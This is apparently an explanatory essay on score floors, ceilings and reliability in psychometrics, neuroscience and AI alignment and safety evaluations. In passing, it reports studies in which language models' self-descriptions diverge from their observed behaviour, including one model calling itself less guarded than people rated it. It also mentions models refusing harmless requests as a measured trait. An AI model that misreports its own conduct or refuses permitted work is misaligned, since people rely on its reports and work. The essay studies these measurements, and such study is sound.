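# Score ceilings and noise floors in alignment and safety evaluations

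## Why a raw score needs two reference points

An evaluation score summarizes in one number how well a system, or a method for studying one, did on a test. It may be the percentage of questions that a language model answers correctly, or the correlation between a prediction and a measurement. Interpreting the score requires two reference points, which are the score a method would get without any relevant information and the best score that the test's data allow. Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers estimate these reference points in different ways.

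Suppose a method scores 72% on two hypothetical tests, A and B. On test A, a method that has learned nothing useful gets 50%, and a perfect one would get 98% because a few entries in the answer key are wrong. On test B, giving the same answer every time gets 65%, and the labels are so noisy that the highest achievable score is 74%. The method has therefore covered 22 of the 48 available points on test A (46%) and 7 of the 9 on test B (78%). On test B, 72% is a good result because it is only two points below the maximum. Anyone who wants to improve the method should work on test A, where 26 points remain.

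### Floor, ceiling and headroom

The *floor* (or noise floor) is the score that is left when someone removes the signal that the test should detect. The *ceiling* is the best score attainable on a given test, given the noise, disagreement or errors in its data. *Headroom* is the ceiling minus the floor. (People also use the word for the room above the latest score, which is a different quantity.) Writing s for the observed score, f for the floor and c for the ceiling, the *normalised score* is

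(s − f) / (c − f)

which comes to 0 at the floor and 1 at the ceiling.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reports a real pair of results much like tests A and B. Garg tested scGPT, a model trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. He measured how well its internal states predict a statistic that depends on how much a gene's activity varies from cell to cell. The score was 0.81 in one dataset and 0.57 in another, where 1 is perfect prediction. But sequencing depth, a technical property of the measurement, predicts some of this statistic on its own. Depth alone scored 0.60 in the first dataset and 0.13 in the second. After normalisation, scGPT had recovered 57% of the headroom in the first dataset and 52% in the second, so most of the difference between the raw scores came from the data.

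The formula can give a normalised score below 0 or above 1. Researchers test game-playing agents on ProcGen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels. The usual floor is the score of an agent that trained without seeing the screen. In the game CoinRun that floor is 5 points, and *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) reports a normalised score of −0.41 on the training levels for an agent acting purely at random. Presumably the blind agent had still learned which way to run. A different floor would have changed the normalised score of every agent in the table.

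*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents improve pieces of engineering work under a time limit, clips scores to the range from 0 to 1. This keeps the leaderboard tidy but hides cases like CoinRun. The benchmark also sets its ceilings in different ways. Six are exact answers, such as every chess puzzle solved, and six are estimates of what the engineering permits. Four add a margin to the best known result, eight come from a model or a reference solution, and two are targets that the task authors chose. *OWE-Bench* acknowledges that some of these ceilings may be out of reach and that agents may beat others. A score of 100% therefore means much less against a chosen target than on the chess puzzles.

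### Where the two numbers come from

Ceilings below 100% have several causes:

- Measurement noise sets a limit whenever the thing to predict is itself a noisy recording, and for that reason Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, hold that raw scores for models of brain activity are hard to interpret alone.
- Disagreement among labellers does the same, since a model that gives one answer per question cannot match several people who give different ones, a problem that *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) met when volunteers judged how alike faces look.
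- A wrong answer key marks correct answers as mistakes, and *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) recalls that experts who rechecked MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, found both erroneous and ambiguous questions.
- The method can have limits of its own, as when a classifier that can only draw straight lines meets two groups with a circular border between them.

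A better method can exceed the limit of a straight-line fit, but not the limits set by noise, disagreement among raters or errors in the answer key. Much confusion comes from treating these two kinds of limit as the same.

*The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues, 2026) builds an artificial case that has both. It starts with two groups that a curved boundary separates perfectly, then replaces 30% of the records with random draws that carry no information about the group. The best possible accuracy is then exactly 85%, because a perfect method gets the intact 70% right and guesses correctly on half of the other 30%. Flexible learning methods came close to 85%, while logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, scored lower.

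With real data, nobody knows the ceiling in advance, and it is hard to estimate well. Chowdhury and colleagues estimated it for predicting readmission, using 99,343 hospital stays of patients with diabetes. Their best model reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes) of 62.2%, only 12.2 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Their estimate of the ceiling was also 62.2%, so they conclude that the hospital records, rather than the algorithms, limit prediction.

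The conclusion may be right, but the match between the two numbers is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The estimate comes from the average confidence of a fitted model, and any model with well-calibrated confidence will score close to its own average confidence, whether or not a better model exists. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore also fit the model on growing shares of the data to see whether the estimate levels off. On the readmission records, the estimate was still rising slowly at the last step, so they report it as a lower bound.

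Floors also have more than one source:

- Chance alone gets half the questions right when there are two equally likely answers.
- A constant answer can do far better than that, since a detector that calls every message harmless is right 95% of the time if 95% of messages are harmless.
- Shuffled labels break the link between question and answer, so whatever score survives when researchers rerun the analysis comes from the procedure and from luck.
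- Systems without structure, such as a neural network with random weights, give the score that a method produces when the network has learned nothing for it to find.

Measuring a floor is worthwhile even where one would expect it to be zero. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents through interactive psychology experiments, includes a script that presses random valid keys. The script ran ten times on each of ten tasks and was scored by the same code as the agents. It scored 0.184 on one level of the benchmark, where statistical tests look for expected patterns in behaviour. With a hundred sessions, some tests come out significant by chance. *CogArena* had already tightened, replaced or dropped a few checks that random key-pressing passed too easily in an earlier run.

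### What a ceiling is not

The most obvious mistake is to confuse the ceiling with the *mathematical maximum of the metric*. Accuracy cannot exceed 100% and a correlation cannot exceed 1, whatever the data. On test B, the metric's maximum is 100%, but the ceiling is 74%.

Psychologists use *ceiling effect* in a different sense, to mean that so many respondents get the top score on a scale that it can no longer distinguish between them. A common threshold is 15% of respondents. *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure* applies this threshold to a scale of patients' independence that ends at 126 points. *The Swedish RAND-36* reports that 64.2% of respondents to a health survey had the highest possible score on the scale for how far emotional problems limit their daily activities. Test B has no ceiling effect in this sense, because nobody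 scores near 100%, but its attainable ceiling is low.

*Saturation* in AI benchmarks is closely related to the ceiling effect. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest observed score. By their index, 29 of 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. They use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling because reliable estimates of noise and ceilings are "rarely available". But if five models all stick at 74%, the best observed score cannot show whether they have reached the test's ceiling or got stuck at the same place below it. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the two are often hard to separate.

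A *human baseline* is the score people get on the test, and it depends on which people take it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consider experts the most informative comparison. The same questions would then have two human baselines, perhaps far apart, but only one ceiling. On a hard exam with a sound answer key, most people score well below the ceiling. A human baseline can also be above the ceiling. For example, a ceiling of 62% for predicting readmission applies to anyone who has only the recorded variables, so a doctor who has also examined the patient might beat it.

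Then there is the *confidence interval*, which describes how precisely someone has measured the score. With 2,000 questions, sampling error puts roughly two points on either side of a score of 72%. That is enough to swallow many of the differences people argue about: *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, warns that a two-point gap on a benchmark of a few thousand items is often within the noise. More questions narrow the interval. They do nothing for the ceiling, and a million questions with labels as noisy as test B's would still stop at 74%. (The floor and the ceiling are usually estimates too, so a normalised score inherits their errors as well as its own.)

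### Probes and reward models

The *probe* is one of two AI research tools whose scores will repeatedly need both reference points. A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from those numbers, such as whether the sentence the network has just processed is true. A probe's success does not by itself show that the network represents the property.

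A high probe score can mislead because the input may already give the answer away. Garg reexamined a 2023 study in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that language models represent the truth of statements along a single direction in their activations. To set a floor, Garg trained a classifier on only the counts of letter and word sequences in each statement, without using a network. On statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, this classifier was right 97% to 99% of the time, so a high probe score on those statements is almost no evidence about the network. When Garg trained the classifier on the number statements and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translation, its accuracy fell to 49%, which is chance, while the published probes reached 97% on the same transfer. Part of the original claim therefore holds up rather well, but the raw scores alone could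 not have shown which part.

The other tool is the *reward model*, which gives any response a number meant to reflect how much people would like it. Developers train it on many *preference pairs*, each consisting of two responses to the same request and a record of which one a person preferred. They then use its numbers to train a language model towards better-liked answers. The usual test of a reward model is to count how often it gives the preferred response the higher number on new pairs. Random guessing would score 50%. The ceiling is harder to determine because people often disagree about which response is better, so no reward model can match all their preferences.

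### The case of safety evaluations

Safety evaluations test whether an AI system can do something dangerous or tends to behave badly, so misreading a raw score can have serious consequences. McCaslin and colleagues warn that overly rigid grading, such as rejecting a correct answer in different units, can lower scores even when a model has strong underlying abilities. Suppose such grading caps scores at 60% on a test of dangerous biology. A model that scores 50% is then close to the maximum, and a reader who doesn't know about the cap will be wrongly reassured.

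Current guidance only partly addresses this. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report statistical uncertainty, agreement between human graders, and a human baseline or another point of comparison, but their summary checklist doesn't include a chance floor or an attainable ceiling. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that work together on AI testing, recommends baselines so that people can tell whether 10% is a strong or a poor result. But it deals mainly with capability tests and leaves out evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a given way.

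*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published evaluation results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Reporting two reference points with each score would be a big change for a field that often omits the test settings.

The two reference points can also be hard to determine, which is a harder problem than poor reporting. A multiple-choice chemistry test has an answer key that experts can recheck and a chance level that anyone can compute. For a deception test, it is much less obvious what the best attainable score would be, or where to find a model with no deception to supply the floor. Can safety evaluations report both numbers, and if only some can, which ones?

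## Reliability ceilings and chance floors in psychometrics

A student who takes two versions of the same exam a week apart will usually get two different marks, even though the student's knowledge has barely changed. Psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement, has a standard account of such differences called *classical test theory*. In *Charles Spearman*, Revelle (2014) traces the theory to a paper Spearman published in 1904.

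### True scores and errors

The theory splits every observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average a person would get over endless repetitions of the test. The errors average zero and have no correlation with the true scores or with the errors in other repetitions. The variance of the observed scores, which measures how widely they spread across people, is therefore the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. *Reliability* is the share that comes from true scores:

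ρ = var(T) / var(X)

If the true scores have a variance of 80 and the errors a variance of 20, reliability is 0.8. We can't observe true scores, but we can estimate reliability by correlating scores on two versions of the test. The errors on the two versions are unrelated, so the correlation comes only from T and equals var(T) / var(X).

Now suppose that someone predicts the observed scores with a method P that has no information about the errors. The covariance of P with X equals its covariance with T, because the errors contribute nothing on average. To turn a covariance into a correlation, one divides by the spread of X, and the errors have made that spread larger. The result is

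corr(P, X) = corr(P, T) × √ρ

The first factor is at most 1, so on average the correlation can't exceed √ρ. A method that predicts the true scores perfectly gets √ρ, which is 0.8 for a test with a reliability of 0.64. In a small sample a method can do better if the errors happen to correlate with its predictions. Noise ceilings in neuroscience are derived from the same argument.

The ceiling is higher than ρ, the correlation researchers measure when they repeat a test, because a repeat measurement has errors that a perfect predictor would not. If two versions of a test correlate at 0.5, a perfect predictor would correlate with either of them at √0.5, or about 0.71.

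Reliability also depends on who takes the test. Suppose a selective school uses the exam from the first example, and its students' true scores have a variance of only 20. The errors are as large as before, but reliability falls from 0.8 to 0.5. *The reliability paradox* describes a similar problem in experimental psychology, where some tasks are bad at telling people apart because they produce a robust effect in nearly everyone. An AI benchmark can fail in the same way if the models it compares are nearly equal.

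### Spearman's correction

When two measures both contain errors, the correlation between them shrinks twice. Spearman's *correction for attenuation* estimates what it would be without the errors:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Here r is the observed correlation, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) gives an example in which self-esteem and perseverance correlated at 0.38 among 2,544 people. The questionnaires had reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.68, so even identical traits would have correlated at only about 0.71. The corrected correlation is 0.38 / 0.71, or about 0.53.

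Spearman used the correction on some small studies of his own, mostly of schoolchildren. According to Revelle, he concluded that simple mental tests had correlated weakly with school performance largely because of poor measurement. Biologists use the formula too. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of yeast, estimates each reliability from the correlation between replicates. Unreliable measurement also shrinks differences between groups. According to *A standard for test reliability in group research*, the observed standardised difference is the true one multiplied by the square root of the outcome's reliability, so a true difference of 0.6 standard deviations appears as 0.42 when reliability is 0.5.

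The correction doesn't improve the measures, as Schumacker warns in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, citing the psychologist Paul Muchinsky. Anyone predicting people's perseverance scores from their self-esteem scores still has only the uncorrected correlation of 0.38 to work with.

### One rater, 80 raters and a perfect model

Raters are repeat measurements as well. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, used an archive of 140 recordings, nearly all by Asian learners of English, in which about 80 trained raters had scored each speaker's fluency. A single rater's scores had a reliability of only 0.371. Averaging k raters leaves the true scores as they are and divides the error variance by k. This leads to a formula that Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910:

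ρₖ = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

Here ρ₁ is the reliability of one rater and ρₖ is the reliability of the average of k raters. With 80 raters, the numerator is 80 × 0.371 = 29.68 and the denominator is 1 + 79 × 0.371 = 30.31, so ρₖ is 0.979. (Uehara did the reverse and inferred the reliability of one rater from the measured reliability of the average.) Most of the gain comes from the first ten raters, with reliability reaching 0.54 for two raters and 0.86 for ten.

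The ceiling for a model that predicts the average rating is √0.979, or about 0.99. One more human rater would have an expected correlation with the average of only √(0.371 × 0.979), or about 0.60, because that rater's score has errors of its own. Uehara also measured this correlation directly and got a mean of 0.62.

Uehara's automated scorer combines five features of the recording, such as the share of time spent pausing, with a language model's judgement of the transcript. On the 130 learner recordings with usable audio, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.818 with the average human rating. A model can exceed the human figure, which the paper's title calls a ceiling, just by being less noisy than one person. The right comparison is 0.60 for a language school that wants to replace one of its examiners, and 0.99 for a researcher who wants to know how much the scorer could improve.

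Even the lower bar depends on which human the scorer is compared with. The median rater correlated at 0.73 with the consensus and the best at 0.88, so a minority of erratic raters must be pulling the mean down. The scorer agreed with the consensus more closely than 81% of the raters did, which is more informative than saying it beat "a human".

Most datasets have far fewer raters. With only two, the ceiling for these recordings would be √0.54, or 0.74. By the same formulas, the scorer's correlation would drop from 0.82 to about 0.61, even though the scorer itself would be no worse.

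Uehara took the method from Uto (2026), *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, which applied it to two collections of essays with two human scores each. The essay figures below are averages of *quadratic weighted kappa*, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more heavily. The speech figures are correlations.

| Ratings | Two single raters with each other | One new rater with the average | Perfect model with the average (ceiling) | Automated scorer |
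|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency of speech, about 80 raters | 0.393 | 0.603 | 0.989 | 0.818 |
| ASAP school essays, two raters | 0.754 | 0.805 | 0.926 | 0.817 |
| ELLIPSE essays by English learners, two raters | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.816 | 0.685 |

(The essay scorers come from other teams, whose target scores or data splits differ somewhat, so these comparisons are approximate.)

Researchers on essay scoring have often treated agreement between two human raters as the ceiling, which would be badly misleading on the ELLIPSE essays. The ceiling there is 0.816, but two humans agree at only 0.501. A standard model that Uto trained scored 0.538, so a reader who took human agreement as the ceiling could conclude that there was nothing left to gain. Uto also tested the formula for the ceiling on simulated essays with known true scores between 0 and 10. At the highest noise level, the two simulated raters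 agreed at 0.482. The formula put the ceiling at 0.806, and a model that output the true scores reached 0.797.

All of this assumes that raters make independent errors. If both raters reward long essays, their agreement makes the scores look more reliable than they are. Uto warns that an ideal model may then fall short of the calculated ceiling. A model that learned to reward length could come closer to that ceiling than one that judged quality perfectly. Reward models have the same problem with labels on preference pairs.

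### Scores that chance produces

The chance floor for a correlation is zero, since that is the average correlation between unrelated scores. Other statistics can have values that seem good even when the data contain no real pattern.

Agreement between two labellers is the standard example. Suppose two reviewers each mark 5% of a chatbot's replies as harmful, choosing them at random. They will agree on 90.5% of the replies, almost always because both have left a reply unmarked. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now known as *Cohen's kappa*:

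κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer kept the same proportions but labelled at random. Kappa is a normalised score with chance agreement as its floor. If the reviewers agree on 96% of the replies, kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / 0.095, or 0.58. If each had marked half the replies as harmful, the same 96% would have given a kappa of 0.92. It is therefore risky to compare kappas from datasets in which harmful replies are rare with kappas from datasets in which they are common.

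Kappa also sets its ceiling at perfect agreement, which may be impossible. If one reviewer marks 5% of the replies and the other marks 10%, they must disagree on at least 5% of the replies. Chance agreement is then 86%, and the highest possible kappa is (0.95 − 0.86) / 0.14, or 0.64.

Exams have a floor for each question. *Item response theory*, a family of models that relate a person's ability to the probability of a correct answer, includes a version with a *guessing parameter* c:

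P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger candidates. As ability falls, the probability levels off at c. Psychometricians usually estimate c from the answers rather than setting it to 0.25 for a question with four options, because real candidates don't guess evenly. A tempting wrong option can lower c below 0.25, and one that everybody rules out raises it. The estimate is often imprecise because it depends on candidates who find the question much too hard, and few tests include many of them. Some versions of the model also replace the 1 in the numerator with an upper limit to allow for strong candidates who slip, which gives the question a ceiling as well as a floor.

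Chance can also make unrelated questions appear to share a cause. Researchers use *factor analysis* to look for a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that could explain why answers to many questions correlate. A factor's eigenvalue measures its strength in units of the variation that one average question contributes. With 100 respondents and 20 unrelated questions, chance alone typically gives the strongest factor an eigenvalue close to 2. *Parallel analysis*, which John Horn introduced in 1965, sets the floor by simulation. The researcher generates many random datasets with the same numbers of respondents and questions, computes the eigenvalues for each, and averages them by rank. The researcher then goes through the factors from the real data in order of strength, keeping each one that is stronger than the average random factor of the same rank and stopping at the first that is not.

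A chance floor based on random data excludes only patterns that also occur in those data. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) found that parallel analysis kept too many factors when language models rated statements about their own behaviour, including 19 small ones that Contreras attributes to the method of measurement. One reason may be that each model answered every statement many times, so the rows of data were not independent, unlike those of random data. Contreras chose five factors after comparing the fit, replicability and interpretability of solutions with five to nine factors.

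The Deliberative Reason Index had a much worse problem with its floor. Political scientists use it to judge whether the preferences of a citizens' panel's members fit the considerations they say matter to them. In *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, Veri (2026) simulated panels whose members answered at random, split each panel in two, and computed how strongly every consideration correlated with every preference in each half. The index treats similar correlations in the two halves as a sign of consistent reasoning, but random answers also produce similar correlations because they are near zero in both halves. Random panels of 30 people scored 0.394 on average, and random panels of 100 scored 0.677. The larger panels scored higher because their correlations were even closer to zero.

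Veri's correction gives less credit to pairs in which both correlations are below a threshold. For random panels of 100, the average score was 0.429 with a threshold of 0.1, −0.096 with 0.2, −0.552 with 0.3 and −0.855 with 0.4. Veri recommends 0.2 because, at that threshold, a score near zero means the answers have no structure. The correction made little difference to the conclusions on real panels. In Winterthur, Switzerland, for example, the original index rose from 0.22 to 0.54 during deliberation, and the corrected one rose from 0.22 to 0.52.

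Veri also says the new version needs no separate calibration for each study, which seems optimistic. At the recommended threshold, random panels of 30 still average 0.13. The gap between small and large random panels has narrowed only from 0.28 to 0.23. It would therefore be safer to simulate the floor for each panel size and report it beside the score.

### Corrected correlations above 1

Critics of Spearman's correction point out that it can produce impossible values, such as correlations above 1. In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) examined tasks that measure how well people suppress an automatic response, such as reading a colour word when asked to name its ink colour. Across 24 of these tasks, the noise in single trials was about eight times as large as the real differences between people. In a simulation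 with typical settings and a true correlation of 0.80, the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1.

Schumacker takes a value above 1 as a sign that the errors are not random, and advises reporting it as 1.0. The simulation counts against this reading, because its errors were random by design. When reliability is low, the formula divides by a small, uncertain number, so sampling error alone can push the result above 1. Rounding down to 1.0 also hides how uncertain the estimate is.

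Reporting an interval for the corrected correlation is more honest than reporting a single value. The usual interval treats the reliabilities as known exactly, while Moss derives one that allows for their uncertainty. In Moss's example, the observed correlation is 0.6 and the two reliabilities are 0.5, each estimated from 100 people, so the corrected correlation is 1.2. With both intervals cut off at 1, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.95 to 1, and Moss's runs from 0.84 to 1.

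Collecting more trials per person helps more than correcting correlations statistically. Rouder and colleagues stress that extra trials reduce the noise that makes the correlations too low, whereas extra participants only make the low estimate more precise. They had hoped to recover the true correlations with statistical models that separate trial noise from real differences between people. The models removed much of the bias, but their estimates remained imprecise.

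A ceiling is easier to estimate than a corrected correlation because it is the square root of a single reliability. If the reliability is between 0.4 and 0.6, the ceiling is between 0.63 and 0.77, a range that is often narrow enough to tell whether a model has room to improve.

### Alpha and the choice of replicate

Most reliability figures are *Cronbach's alpha*. Alpha treats the questions in a test as small repeat measurements of the same thing and estimates the reliability of the total score from how strongly they correlate. In its standardised form, it is the Spearman–Brown formula applied to the average correlation between questions. A long test can therefore have a high alpha even if its questions correlate weakly. For example, forty questions with an average correlation of 0.2 have an alpha of 0.91.

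Alpha can err in both directions. Moss notes that it can underestimate reliability when some questions measure the trait better than others, which makes the ceiling too low. It overestimates reliability when questions share an error. For example, a headache on the day of an exam affects every answer, so alpha counts its effect as part of the true score. Other estimators account for unequal questions, but detecting the headache's effect would require a second session.

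The 0.979 for the fluency ratings is also an alpha, calculated across raters instead of questions. All the raters judged the same 90 seconds of speech, so the figure doesn't account for day-to-day variation in a learner's fluency. The ceiling is therefore 0.99 for predicting what people think of these recordings, but it would be lower for predicting how fluent the learners generally are.

In a more drastic case, Contreras tested language models for the same tendencies in two formats, with statements to rate and with scenarios that offered four possible actions. The five scales had alphas of at least 0.93 in the rating format, but the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

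### Reliable answers that measure the wrong thing

Shared error is a particular danger when researchers give personality questionnaires to language models. Suppose one model answers 4 to every question on a scale from 1 to 5 and another always answers 2. If agreeing with any question raises the score for the same trait, the first model will appear to have more of that trait, and a group of such models will have a perfect alpha of 1.

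Psychologists guard against this with *reverse-keyed* items. In a neuroticism questionnaire, agreeing with "I worry about things" counts towards the trait, and agreeing with "I keep my cool" counts against it. A model that answers 4 to both gets a neutral score. Half the difference between its average answers to the two kinds of item measures the trait, and half their sum measures its tendency to pick high or low numbers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as substitutes for survey respondents, uses a similar index and compares each model with the human average.

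Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this method to 56 language models and 20,993 people who had answered the same 300-item personality inventory. People who agreed with the forward items tended to disagree with the reversed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 across the five traits. For the models, the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. If r is this correlation, bias accounts for (1 + r) / 2 of the systematic differences between respondents, which is 81–90% for the models and 9–16% for the people.

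Meyer and colleagues then looked at alpha across 29 personality and risk measures. On measures whose items nearly all pointed the same way, the models had alphas between 0.85 and 0.96, which most psychologists would consider good or excellent. These high values came from the bias, since alpha fell to around zero or below on balanced measures, and was −0.52 on one behavioural task.

The correlations stay positive when the five models that gave the same answer to every item are excluded from the 56. A general tendency to agree doesn't explain the correlations, because some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones. However, 46 of the 56 were open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models had about half as much bias on average, though still more than the average person, and ten is too few for firm conclusions about the most capable systems.

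Human questionnaires may be unsuitable for language models because they include items about things models don't do, such as going to parties. To test this, Contreras wrote 300 items about things models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and gave them to 25 models. The models also produced 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts. A panel of three language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

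The human ratings and the model judges' ratings correlated at 0.51 on average, while the models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. Contreras estimated the reliability of the human ratings at 0.31 to 0.62, depending on the trait, which sets a ceiling of 0.55 to 0.78 on the correlations, so noise in the ratings alone doesn't explain the low result. Guardedness, meaning caution and a readiness to refuse, had the most reliable human ratings of the five traits, yet its correlation with self-report was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Self-report correlated best with the human ratings on verbosity, at 0.40, or 71% of the ceiling, but with only 25 models the confidence interval includes zero.

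A correlation can also be low because the models barely differ, or because their scores cluster at one end of the scale. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) checked for both. It found that the link between self-report and behaviour was different for the usual personality traits than for questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which concern attitudes and intentions towards a specific action. When the models answered the planned-behaviour questions in assigned personas, their ranking stayed consistent in all 16 combinations of task and question type, so a lack of variation in those answers can't explain the difference.

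One of Contreras's results should worry anyone who uses language models to check other language models. On responsiveness, a broad trait close to being a good assistant, self-report correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings. A developer who had validated the questionnaire against model judges alone would have thought it worked. The difference between the two correlations is only just statistically significant, and Contreras calls it suggestive.

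## Scoring a target against itself or a repeat measurement

Psychologists usually calculate a ceiling by putting a reliability into a formula. A more direct method is to run the whole test with the target in place of the thing being tested. For example, before testing how well an artificial network predicts a person's brain activity, a neuroscientist can check how well one recording of that brain predicts another. The result is a *self-mapping ceiling*. The practice usually goes by other names: self-projection in cell biology, split-half or retest reliability in psychology, and noise ceilings or inter-animal consistency in neuroscience.

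A researcher can score a target against the same data, a repeat measurement, or another individual of the same kind. The score usually drops at each step, because repeating the measurement adds noise and using another individual adds real differences as well.

### The same data, a repeat, or another individual

Matching a dataset to itself tests the matching method alone. The Allen Institute's *Human Basal Ganglia Mapping Evaluation* does this for two algorithms that sort brain cells into known types by their gene activity. The institute ran both algorithms on the dataset used to define those types. It scored them by F1, which is 1 only if an algorithm finds every cell of a type and adds none that belong elsewhere. The scores were 0.985 and 0.988 for the broadest of five levels of types, and 0.630 and 0.592 for the finest.

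A laboratory that scores 0.58 when sorting new cells into the finest types should therefore not attribute that score to its samples, since the algorithms score only 0.63 on the original data. That 0.63 is a limit of these algorithms and not of the data, because a lookup table that had memorised every cell would score 1 on the same test, though it would be useless on new cells.

A replicate adds measurement noise. Kazemian (2025), in *Model-Brain Mapping Methods*, a lecture at Stanford, lists some sources of noise in brain recordings, including head movements, eye movements and wandering attention. To measure how much noise there is, researchers show each picture several times, split the repeats into two halves, and correlate the average responses. (Each half has only half the data, so they often use the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the full set.)

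Scoring a target against another individual adds real differences between the two. According to *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2025), even the number of neurons in the neocortex can differ up to twofold between two people.

Suppose a method scores one person's brain recording at 0.95 against itself, 0.80 against a second session with the same person and 0.60 against another person's recording. An AI model that scores 0.57 does nearly as well as another human brain, which is impressive if the aim is to model human vision in general. A company building an implant for this one person should compare the model with 0.80, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

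### Upper and lower noise ceilings

Neuroscientists use *representational similarity analysis* to compare brains and networks without pairing up their parts. The researcher shows the same pictures to a person and a network and records, for each of them, how much the responses to each pair of pictures differ. With 100 pictures, this gives a *dissimilarity matrix* of 4,950 numbers for the person and another for the network. The network's score is the correlation between its matrix and each person's, averaged over everyone in the study.

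Even the true model of what these brains have in common would score below 1, because the matrices contain noise and people differ. Nobody has the true model, so Nili and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, estimate its score from above and below:

1. The upper bound uses the average of everyone's matrices. The researcher correlates this average with each person's matrix and takes the mean. No other matrix can score higher on these people, because the average lies at their centre. The true model should score lower, since the average has absorbed some of each person's noise.
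2. The lower bound leaves one person out, averages the other matrices, and correlates that average with the matrix of the person left out. The researcher repeats this for everyone and takes the mean. Nobody's noise is now on both sides, but an average of a few people is still noisy, so the true model should score higher.

(For a Pearson correlation, the researcher standardises each matrix before averaging. For a rank correlation, the researcher converts it to ranks.)

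The two bounds can be far apart. If each matrix is the true one plus independent noise, with reliability ρ, the true model scores √ρ on average, just as a perfect predictor does in psychometrics. With n people, the bounds are approximately

upper = √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

lower = √(ρ × ρₙ₋₁)

where ρₙ₋₁ is the reliability of the average of the other n − 1 people. For a reliability of 0.25, this gives:

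| People | Lower bound | True model | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The upper bound is also misleading when the data are pure noise. With four people, it is still 0.5, while the lower bound is 0. The example with real brain scans in Nili and colleagues' paper also has four people.

*Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* calculates both the lower and upper bounds, while *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* plots only the lower bound and calls it the noise ceiling. A good model can exceed a lower bound even when the analysis is correct.

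Nili and colleagues recommend looking for a better model if the best one falls short of the ceiling, and improving the experiment if the best model reaches a ceiling far below 1. Schütt and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, add that a score close to the ceiling means only that the model has not been rejected, since more data could still reveal its faults. They also consider a score above zero weak evidence. Nearly any system responds similarly to pictures that look almost identical, so even very different systems tend to have positively correlated matrices.

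### How the mapping changes the ceiling

Other researchers predict brain responses directly. They fit a mapping from a network's units to an animal's neurons and test it on new pictures. The ceiling between two animals depends on which mappings the researchers allow.

Thobani and colleagues demonstrated this on artificial networks, where they could measure every unit. They trained copies of one vision network that differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the training images. They then predicted one copy's responses from another's. Linear regression predicted responses in the middle layers only moderately well, so a researcher might have concluded that the copies had learned different things.

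The low ceiling came from the mapping rather than from differences between the copies, which were very similar. Each layer computes weighted sums and then passes them through a curved *activation function*. Before this step, the responses of two copies were almost linearly related, but the curve obscured the relationship. Thobani and colleagues therefore undid the curve, fitted a linear mapping, and applied the curve again. The predictions became much more accurate, and a far more flexible seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns did not do substantially better.

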